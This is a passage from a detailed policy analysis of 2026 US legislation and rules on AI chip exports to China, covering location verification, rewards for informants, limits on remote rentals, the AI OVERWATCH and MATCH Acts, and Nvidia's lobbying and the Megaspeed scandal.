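### Stolen keys and silent chips

A smuggler cannot speed up the signal but could try to copy a chip's secret key. A cheap computer in Singapore could then use the key to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Extracting keys from hardware is difficult, and a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to do it 10,000 times unless the chips shared a design flaw. All versions of the bill require Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating the checks on a large scale. This is the right thing to estimate because the checks are meant to make smuggling expensive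 rather than impossible.

A much cheaper way to evade the location check is to keep the chip offline. A company can train a model in a data centre with no internet connection, where the chip will not respond to pings. Trade associations opposing the bill pointed out that some lawful customers also keep their data centres offline for security. BIS would then be unable to tell from a missing response whether a chip was held by a smuggler or by a lawful customer such as a bank.

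The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that offline sites can use inspections or certificates instead. This lets lawful customers comply, but a smuggler could also use it to avoid the electronic check. Rehman's main complaint about the inspections is that the bill calls them only "periodic". An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can replace missing servers with borrowed or dummy ones, as allegedly happened in the case reported by the Examiner. Unannounced visits and a cryptographic test of each machine would make this much harder, and the June text would let Commerce demand both.

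CSET's researchers compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, inspections of chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. They assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four criteria. They then simulated more than ten million scenarios with different assumptions. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. Feldgoise warned that pings still have serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

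The March version required exporters to tell BIS when a check could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries, after a reasonable time for repairs. Under the June version, Commerce "may" require these reports. Without them, an exporter could ping a chip, get no answer and never tell BIS.

### Cost, privacy and what a location reveals

The electronic checks look cheap. IAPS estimated that they would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The change to the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. Even the higher total is about 0.01 per cent of the quarterly revenue Nvidia reported in November 2026. But the estimate leaves out the staff who would investigate failed checks, and the amendment gives BIS no money to hire them.

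Estimates of the time needed differ more. Critics of the original 180-day deadline said major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. IAPS thought a software update could be ready in as little as six months. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's own documents, its processors already contain the necessary key. Under the June amendment, the act cannot be read as requiring physical changes to hardware for location checks, so the six-month estimate is more relevant.

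Supporters of the bill say it would reveal little about customers. A ping does not show what data a chip is processing or which model it is running, and cloud operators already record each chip's temperature and power use. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that companies would keep the location data and contact the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

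Both the original bill and the June amendment let the Commerce Department keep a record of where every covered chip is and who is using it, and require companies to supply the information. A foreign government or bank could reasonably object to that, but some safety advocates consider the record one of the bill's main attractions. Rehman, for example, wants it to be compulsory because it might later help to verify an international treaty on AI.

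Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that a location ping cannot identify who is using a chip. A GPU in Singapore might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. The article is right about this, and the drafters had dropped the first bill's study of workload verification, which might have led to a way to check what chips were being used for. The article also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale, which is less persuasive because the bill does not require real-time tracking.

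### Nvidia, Beijing and the fear of backdoors

Nvidia campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Commercially, it worried that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips if they thought the US government could monitor or disable them. Some would then buy from Huawei, at least when Huawei had chips to spare. Critics compared the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read people's messages. The government abandoned it after a public outcry.

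The comparison doesn't fit a ping, which gives nobody access to the data on a chip. It better fit the original bill's second stage, which included a study of ways to alter smuggled chips. That text had been public for more than two months when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20, so the idea that Americans wanted a backdoor already had some basis.

The sponsors answered with the clause on kill switches, which says that the act may not be read as an order to require them. This is weaker than the explicit ban the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes. Commerce could still require kill switches under another law, and the June text expressly preserves its other powers. The clause gives a Chinese buyer little assurance, because it covers only how one American statute is interpreted and a later Congress could change it.

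Supporters also stress that the chip's owner would control the location software. They quote Nvidia's own statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". This control should reassure honest customers, but it also lets smugglers switch the software off. As long as owners have it, the scheme can catch smugglers only if switching the software off has consequences, which is another reason the reporting rule matters.

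### From "no evidence" to an admission

In May 2025, the month the bill was introduced, Huang said in Taiwan, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes and said that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully" (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). The weight is a poor argument, since smugglers were sending the machines as freight with false paperwork.

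Others in industry and government soon contradicted him or moved away from his position. Kessler called chip smuggling "just a fact". David Sacks, who agreed with Huang about selling to China, said companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". That December, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

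Nvidia had therefore built something close to a location check while its trade association was fighting a law that would require one. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" in July 2025 and "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster later told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details privately with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. But the account fits a remark that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund attributed to Nvidia, that software-based verification was "technically feasible to develop".

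Huang dropped his denial on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips. He called the supply chain "complicated and vast", with "sources of leakages". By then several prosecutions were public, and Congress was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public. According to Mollman, he replied that "it was not a lie" because he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

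Huang's written statement was narrower than his spoken admission. He wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips "to any customer it believed was diverting" them. A company can truthfully say this if it has never found out where its chips went, and Caro argues that Nvidia built its business so that it never had to ask where they went. This also suggests why the industry might resist a cheap and feasible check. Once Nvidia can see that a customer's chips have stopped responding to the check, it can no longer sell that customer more in good faith without finding out why.

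Huang described Fleet Intelligence to the senators as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", and announced new posts for a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone. The software can help customers track their own chips, but it is voluntary, and a smuggler will not choose to install it. In May, Dorsey had argued for the bill on the grounds that Nvidia's opt-in service lacked only a requirement to use it.

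### The committee vote and the wide support

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. The bill's official entry, as reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, reads "by the Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0", which means a recorded vote. Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS* gives the same count. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) instead reported a voice vote, in which nobody records a count. Committees often take a voice vote first and a recorded one later the same day, which may explain the discrepancy. The Congressional Record (2026) confirms that the committee sent the bill on with amendments, but neither it nor the committee's own announcement includes vote figures.

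The same committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2 in January, so this margin was only slightly better. The larger difference was in the White House's attitude, which let Republicans vote for the Chip Security Act without defying Trump. Sacks had fought the GAIN AI Act and publicly endorsed an attack on AI OVERWATCH, but the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for exploring location verification on advanced chips. Huizenga said that officials had also given him technical help with the Chip Security Act.

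The Chip Security Act also let people who disagreed about exports vote the same way. Brian Mast said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that if America was going to export advanced AI chips, it had to be confident that China's military would not get them. A member who wanted to sell H200s to China and one who wanted to sell nothing could both accept that, because smuggling undermines either policy. The original bill even adopted some of Nvidia's language, declaring that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide and that better security could allow larger shipments to friendly countries. The June amendment asks Commerce to recommend where it could relax the controls for chips that have the new protections.

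The bill also served both the hawks and the safety groups. The *Action Alert* (2026) from FDD Action, a hawkish lobbying group, urged committee members to vote yes because China was using smuggled chips to power its AI models. Safety advocates gained a first step towards governments knowing where the world's AI hardware is. Companies that sell location technology had an interest as well. One of them, GeoComply, wrote a paper with ASF in favour of the bill, *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, which counted 33 sponsors in the House and 9 in the Senate.

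The sponsors won some of this support by weakening the bill. They accepted later deadlines, a choice of methods, a waiver and optional reporting, but the industry association still opposed the bill. How much smuggling the act would stop now depends largely on the Commerce Department, which cleared the H20 and the H200 for China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only if the government cares about restricting China's access to chips. A reluctant Commerce Department could accept certificates from most exporters and seldom ask for a ping.

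Even strict enforcement would not stop Chinese companies from using chips remotely. A company in Shenzhen can rent Nvidia's best processors in a Malaysian data centre, and those processors would pass the location check.

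## Two narrower bills: rewards for informants and limits on rented computing

Two other chip bills each passed one chamber of Congress in 2026 with almost no opposition. In January the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control the renting of chips over the internet. In May the Senate approved without objection the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people to report smuggling. Neither bill had become law by early December, but by then Commerce had issued its own rule restricting renting.

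### Paying people to report smugglers

BIS has few investigators, but many other people witness large-scale smuggling. In the $170 million smuggling case that prosecutors announced in March 2026, a Thai company allegedly ordered 750 servers from a Californian supplier, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). Sales staff, freight agents and warehouse workers all handle an order like that, and any of them might notice something wrong. To give such people a reason to come forward, Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, modelled their bill on the whistleblower programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator.

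The text the Senate passed (Congressional Record, 2026) lets almost anyone report a suspected violation, including noncitizens, but excludes federal employees acting within their duties and people on three government blacklists. Informants can report anonymously, for instance through a lawyer, though Commerce may ask for a name before it pays. To earn a reward, they must volunteer information that Commerce does not already have and submit it under penalty of perjury.

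Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open an investigation. If the information led to a fine, Commerce could pay the informant 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collected, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was.

Suppose two employees of an American distributor jointly report that it is selling servers to a front company for a Chinese buyer. Commerce fines the distributor $100 million but collects only $60 million before the company goes bankrupt. The reward must then be between $6 million and $18 million. If Commerce sets it at 20 per cent of the amount collected, the two employees split $12 million equally.

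The $60 million goes into a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund, which pays the reward and the programme's costs. Once Commerce has paid every reward it owes, it can spend the rest on other export enforcement, and whatever remains at the end of the fiscal year goes to the Treasury. The bill provides no other new money, so until the first fines came in, BIS would have to build the reporting website and meet the 60-day deadline out of its existing budget.

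The bill would also bar employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening or harassing an informant. Victims of retaliation could sue in federal court for reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. These protections would help an employee of a Californian server maker much more than a warehouse worker in Malaysia, who could collect a reward but would struggle to enforce an American judgment against a local shell company.

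Shell companies are another problem because they tend to disappear before anybody can collect a fine, which would leave an informant's 30 per cent share worth nothing. Seized chips would not count towards the reward either, since the formula covers only fines. Informants would therefore gain most by reporting companies that can pay, such as server makers, large distributors or Nvidia itself.

Compliance staff and internal auditors, who may be the first to see the evidence, generally could not collect a reward unless they had reported the problem inside the company and waited 120 days. They could go to Commerce sooner if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation, or that they had to act to prevent serious financial harm. The waiting period gives companies time to correct honest mistakes, but a dishonest company could use it to move the chips.

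Both halves of the alliance supported the bill. ARI endorsed it, as Rocco noted in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, and John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi cosponsored the House version.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

Informants can help BIS only when somebody has broken the law, and renting chips to Chinese companies was legal for years. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley. The regulations covered goods that moved, and software or technical information that someone abroad received. A developer in Shanghai could send data to a chip in Malaysia and get back a trained model without ever receiving the chip.

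However, the chip controls were meant to stop the model from being trained. A company could rent thousands of Blackwell chips even though it could not legally buy any for its offices in China.

The published figures cover only parts of this trade. *Remote Access Security Act*, by the data-centre services company Introl, reports that Chinese companies had used more than 2,300 Blackwell GPUs through rentals abroad. If these were GB200s, they had about as much TPP as 5,800 H200s. The true total is probably much larger. Nvidia's deals with Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation in Washington, were reportedly worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). But some of those chips may have gone to China, so the sum may include more than rentals.

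In November 2026, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent even more Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared that the scandal over Jensen Huang would lead to a crackdown, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

### Chips bought by foreign subsidiaries

Some Chinese companies could apparently buy the chips through subsidiaries abroad instead of renting them. Since November 2023 BIS had required a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, wherever it operated. But after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

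BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, with guidance that the requirement did apply. A spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026) said the requirement had "been in place since 2023". If so, anyone who had sold Blackwells to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence had broken the rules. Chris McGuire blamed BIS for failing to enforce them.

Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* reported a claim that these subsidiaries had bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. There is no official count, but if the claim is right and the chips were Blackwells, the loophole mattered more than the whole dispute over the H200. Even 200,000 GB200s would have as much TPP as 505,000 H200s, more than twice the number Beijing reportedly planned to let in.

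The guidance let legitimate data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). McGuire also complained that BIS had not made clear whether it was policing orders that Chinese subsidiaries abroad place directly with TSMC. A subsidiary that could no longer buy Blackwells could still rent them from a nearby Malaysian company.

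### The Remote Access Security Act

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, wrote the Remote Access Security Act to cover rented computing. It would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act. BIS could then require a licence when a foreign person used a controlled American item over a network, if the Commerce Secretary determined that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Bill Huizenga argued in the House debate that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

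The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0, and House leaders then used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Nobody spoke in opposition. All 22 votes against the bill came from Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026).

The speakers had different reasons for supporting it. Huizenga warned of Americans becoming "subservient to the Chinese Communist Party". Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, attacked Trump for scrapping the Diffusion Rule, which had addressed remote access, without replacing it. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, worried that China could use rented chips to train "systems that evade human oversight", a danger more often raised by AI safety groups.

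Baumgartner also told the House that the bill covered people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its text, however, applies to any "foreign person" and any item under American export jurisdiction, and lets the Commerce Secretary decide which uses are dangerous. A future secretary could require licences for French companies or for ordinary software.

Cloud companies had reason to dislike such an open-ended power. The industry expected higher compliance costs, as well as privacy problems from checking customers' identities and monitoring their activity, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). A chipmaker may have a few hundred large buyers, but a cloud provider can have many thousands of customers who sign up online, some through resellers. The bill also covers access that results from negligence, so a provider could face civil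 penalties for failing to discover that a customer had a Chinese parent company. The bill would not change the proof of intent required for criminal liability.

These objections are reasonable for small accounts but weaker for the rentals that worry Congress, because a customer who wants thousands of Blackwell chips for months negotiates a contract, and the provider can ask who owns the company renting them.

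### Commerce acts without the bill

On 16 November 2026, days after Huang resigned, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that sets a size limit of this kind. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million TPP, equal to 200 GB300s or about 758 H200s. The 2,300 rented Blackwells would be more than seven times the limit.

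The rule gets around the 2009 opinion by regulating the chips rather than the rental. It also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, so it has not banned large rentals outright.

BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show people. That exemption will be hard to enforce, because the same chips can train a language model and an operator may not know what its customer is running.

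A Chinese company could also stay under the limit at each of several data centres. BIS anticipated this, so it adds together sites that are networked to work as one. Ten unconnected sites could still provide 2,000 GB300s between them, which would be awkward for training one large model but fine for running finished ones. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the method of adding up sites to be key issues for industry, which can comment until 19 January 2027. Its *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

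Lawler's bill would put the new controls on firmer legal ground and extend them to rentals that the rule does not reach.

| How a Chinese company gets computing power | Position after the November rule | What the Remote Access Security Act would add |
|---|---|---|
| Its subsidiary in Malaysia buys chips | Licence needed | Nothing |
| It rents more than 12 million TPP abroad | Licence needed for the data centre's chips | Power to license the rental itself |
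| It rents less than that abroad | No licence needed because of the Chinese customer | Power to license the rental |
| It rents chips in the United States | Apparently no licence, since no chip leaves the country | Power to license the rental |

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written its rule. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. Reuters reported that White House officials were discussing at the time whether to push out Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, so the statement suggests that the pressure for the rule came from outside his department.

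### Easy votes

Both bills stalled after passing one chamber. The Senate's informant bill reached the House in May, and wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* listed it as "held at the desk", meaning the House had received it but not sent it to a committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved its own version in April. Lawler's bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and lawmakers were still urging its passage in mid-November. An earlier version had passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate.

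*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, approved three chip bills for the annual defence bill. The bills on informant rewards and rented computing were not among them, although one of the three, the AI OVERWATCH Act, includes its own language on remote access.

The wide support reflected some real agreement. As with the Chip Security Act, members who disagreed about selling H200s to China could still agree on stopping smugglers and on keeping Chinese companies from renting Blackwells. The Senate passed the informants bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator could have blocked.

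But lawmakers also risked little by supporting these bills. The informants bill would not prohibit any sale that is now legal. Lawler's bill would allow Commerce to restrict rentals without requiring it to. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell to other buyers if a data centre loses its Chinese customers. Neither bill would have taken a decision away from Trump, as the GAIN AI Act would have. His administration formally opened H200 sales to China in the same week that the House voted to let it control renting.

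The low political risk of voting yes explains the margins better than deep agreement does, because members who cared strongly about either bill had months to get it through the other chamber. The cloud companies' objections may have slowed Lawler's bill in particular. The Banking Committee released the informants bill without resistance on the day the Senate passed it, but held Lawler's for most of the year.

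## The AI OVERWATCH Act and the defence bill for 2027

A year after the GAIN AI Act was dropped from the defence bill, Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren were trying again with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress review licences for weaker ones. Brian Mast had introduced it in the House in December 2025, and Banks led it in the Senate. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the defence bill for fiscal 2027, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking machines.

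### What the bill would bar and what it would allow

The Trump administration already refuses to let Nvidia sell Blackwells to China, so the ban would change little at first. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which carries Banks's press release, describes the ban as affirming the president's policy and extending it for 18 months. But Trump could no longer change the policy on his own. He had said in August 2025 that he might allow sales of a less powerful Blackwell, and Huang was still making the case to House investigators for Blackwell sales in December 2026.

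If a change of policy let Chinese companies receive as many GB300s as the 879,868 chips that BIS approved for them between December 2025 and May 2026, they would gain the processing performance of 3.3 million H200s. That is more than five times IFP's highest estimate of Huawei's total output in 2026.

According to Banks's release, the bill writes into law the controls in the January 2026 rule on the H200. That rule lets BIS consider chips with a TPP below 21,000. If the bill uses the same threshold, it would bar even the half-strength B30A, which has a TPP of about 30,000. Nvidia could still design a chip just under the threshold, as it did with the A800 and the H20, and that chip could be about a third more powerful than the H200.

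Sales of the H200 itself would stay legal under licence, with more steps. Commerce would have to license each export, so it could not give blanket approval for a whole class of sales. Before approving a licence, it would have to certify to Congress that the export would not:

- undermine American supply or divert capacity at the world's foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs;
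- violate existing controls on who may have the chips and what they may do with them; or
- help unauthorised parties use the chips remotely.

Congress would then have 30 days to block the licence, according to Faisal.

The first item comes from the GAIN AI Act. Banks's release says the January rule had already adopted that act's "core principles", which is a generous description because the administration that issued the rule had just helped defeat the act. The GAIN AI Act, however, required the seller to sign the certificate and risk a penalty if it was false. Under AI OVERWATCH the Commerce Department would sign, and its record is not encouraging, since the risk of diversion was rated low for every application in the licence records that Mast published.

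The bill also has language on remote access, aimed at Chinese companies that use advanced chips in data centres abroad. Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania supports this language. Commerce had restricted large rentals of this kind by rule in November, but it could withdraw the rule as quickly as it issued it.

| Way for a Chinese company to get computing power | Policy in early December 2026 | Under the AI OVERWATCH Act |
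|---|---|---|
| Buying Blackwells or better | BIS refuses, but the president can change the policy | Barred for at least 18 months |
| Buying H200s | Case-by-case licence | Licence possible after certification and 30 days for Congress |
| Using advanced chips in a data centre abroad | Licence needed for the chips if the volume is large | Limits written into law |
| Buying chips too weak to need a licence | Allowed | Apparently still allowed |

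The trade covered by the last row includes the Chinese orders for more than $35 billion worth of RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. By comparison, Nvidia's licensed sales of H200s and similar chips came to $2.4 billion in their best quarter.

The bill would also do little about H200s that have already been exported. About 600,000 are reportedly in Hong Kong warehouses; these count as exports to China, and Beijing decides whether they go any further. Banks's summary of the bill does not mention cancelling licences that BIS has already granted.

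The last provision in Banks's release requires the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for the whole government to win the AI race against China. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) endorsed the bill, even though many safety advocates think a race is what is most likely to make AI dangerous.

### Thirty days to block a licence

Mast modelled the review on the one Congress has for foreign arms sales, but the power is weaker than that comparison suggests. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure in both chambers and sending it to the president, who can veto it. Opponents would therefore need two-thirds majorities in both the House and the Senate to stop an H200 licence that the president wants.

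Arms sales show how hard it is for Congress to block a sale the president supports. In 2019 both chambers passed resolutions against selling weapons to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The AI OVERWATCH Act got 42 of 44 votes in Mast's committee, but members would find it much harder to override a president of their own party on a particular sale than to vote for a procedure.

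BIS approved 21 applications for China between December 2025 and May 2026, or three or four a month, averaging about 42,000 chips each. Congress could plausibly read that many notices, but it could hardly debate and vote on all of them within 30 days.

The advance notice may prove more useful than the power to block sales. Gregory Meeks and Warren had to demand information on the H200 sales, and the public saw the approvals only in November 2026, when BIS had been granting them for up to a year. With advance notice, Congress would have known that Tencent was about to get 150,000 chips while it could still object. A company or official who expects a public fight over a sale may also decide not to propose it.

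### What 18 months would cover

An earlier version of the bill barred the strongest chips for two years. The sponsors had cut that to 18 months by mid-July 2026, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted.

The six-month concession would give Trump control of the decision for the second half of 2028. If he signs the defence bill around 20 December 2026 and the bar begins that day, an 18-month bar would end around 20 June 2028. He would then have seven months in office in which he could offer Blackwells to Beijing, compared with one month under a two-year bar. There is no sign that anybody chose 18 months for this reason, and it may have been a compromise with the chipmakers' supporters in the Senate.

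By June 2028 the argument for selling Blackwells will also be easier to make. Nvidia plans to release Vera Rubin and a stronger version of it by then, and perhaps Feynman. The H200 was one generation old when Trump cleared it in December 2025, and officials justified the sale by saying that China would not be getting the best chips. Blackwell will be at least that far behind. Whether it would still be too strong to sell depends on how quickly Huawei improves, but the date in the bill is fixed regardless of Huawei's progress.

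After the bar expires, sales would not automatically become legal. BIS could go on refusing licences, and Congress could pass another bar.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines, which China still buys from abroad in very large quantities. American companies have complained for years that they cannot supply Chinese factories that their Dutch and Japanese competitors can sell to.

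The bill would restrict the sale and servicing of equipment from ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have 150 days to bring their own export controls into line. If the bill became law around 20 December, the deadline would fall in the second half of May 2027. The implied threat is that if the two governments did nothing, Washington, which already claims authority over some foreign-made machines that contain American technology, could apply its own rules to more of them.

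These machines need spare parts, software and regular attention from the maker's engineers, so a ban on servicing would gradually reduce what China's existing factories can produce, whereas a ban on new sales slows the growth of Chinese chipmaking. The negotiators softened the servicing provision so that ASML and similar companies would need American permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban. As with the H200, the effect would then depend on how often the Commerce Department granted permission.

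ASML has more to lose immediately than Nvidia. It expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Faisal, whereas Nvidia has told investors to expect none from the chips in question. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar Blackwell sales that are already prohibited, but the MATCH Act would take existing business from a European company and so hurt an ally whose cooperation the controls depend on.

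The two bills would also take effect at different speeds. If the United States refuses to sell finished chips, Chinese developers have less computing power within months. Restrictions on chipmaking machines take years to reduce the number of chips China produces, partly because Chinese factories can keep using the equipment they have already bought. But if the restrictions work, Huawei would have fewer factories to make its chips, and so would be less able to fill the gap left by Nvidia, as Huang warns it will.

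This measure also best fits the aims of people who want AI to develop more slowly everywhere. Nvidia chips kept out of China mostly go to American buyers instead, whereas blocking sales of ASML's machines to China should reduce the number of AI chips in the world, unless factories elsewhere buy the same machines and use them just as heavily. ARI did not make this argument in public, and a Republican audience would probably not have welcomed it.

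### From Mast's committee to the Senate's package

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, six days after conservative influencers began the online campaign against it. The committee approved versions of the other two bills later in the year. Their sponsors then tried to add them to the defence bill, and on 15 July all three were reported to be in the Senate manager's amendment. Banks's office reposted an assessment that this was "a big win for China hawks" and showed broad support among senior senators.

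On 14 July Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill because they opposed the war with Iran and thought the bill too expensive. The House passed its own version that month by only 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Neither vote was about chips, but a final bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate, so the leaders might have welcomed measures that Banks and Warren both wanted.

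By mid-October the full Senate had still not passed a version, so *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill the House had passed with the one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. On paper the three measures were in a weaker position than the GAIN AI Act had been a year earlier, when 77 senators voted for the bill containing it. But a handful of negotiators had still left the GAIN AI Act out of the final bill. In 2026 the sponsors concentrated on getting the agreement of the people who would write the final text.

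### Lobbying in the autumn

By late September, Nvidia and AMD were asking the Trump administration to have the chip provisions removed or softened, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). This method had worked for Nvidia in 2025. Warren objected to Nvidia's influence and pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations.

A former congressional staff member who had dealt with Nvidia for several months told Reuters that the company was considered the biggest opponent of both the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, also opposed the measures, arguing that they could harm American competitiveness and complicate export policy.

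The second of those complaints has some merit. A seller of H200s would have to satisfy the January rule, wait for Commerce to certify the sale, and then wait again for Congress. If Nvidia is right that Chinese buyers choose a supplier partly for its reliability, it could lose sales that BIS would have approved because of the extra uncertainty, which many of the bill's supporters would consider an advantage.

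White House officials lobbied openly against the GAIN AI Act in 2025. As of July 2026, the administration had not taken a public position on the three new bills, and in November it declined to comment on them. "The hurdle these bills need to clear is getting the White House onboard," said ARI's spokesman, Chris MacKenzie.

### The Megaspeed scandal

In early November 2026, news outlets reported that Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore company Megaspeed whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. He admitted the relationship but denied giving her confidential information or believing that she worked for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she is a spy.

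Congress was more interested in Megaspeed, which had bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. The US government suspects the company of helping China obtain chips that the export rules forbid. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. According to Mollman, Huang later told senators that Nvidia's people had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and thought the company was keeping them from "some of the boxes".

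In May 2025, a month before Nvidia cut off Megaspeed, he said publicly that there was no evidence of any AI chips being diverted. In December 2026 he still said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any. He may be right, since a customer may have other reasons to hide its boxes, but Nvidia was worried enough to give up a very large account.

Huang resigned on 12 November. That day the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters that he favoured limiting China's access to the technology and that there was "a developing consensus in Congress", Reuters reported. A Senate aide said Republicans were keen to put new restrictions in the defence bill. Members of both parties also criticised the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over the administration's refusal to put dozens of Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, and asked whether his department was supervising Nvidia's exports properly.

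MacKenzie thought the White House would now face consequences for siding with Nvidia against Congress. The company's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, so he was chief executive when he went to testify.

### Two days of questions

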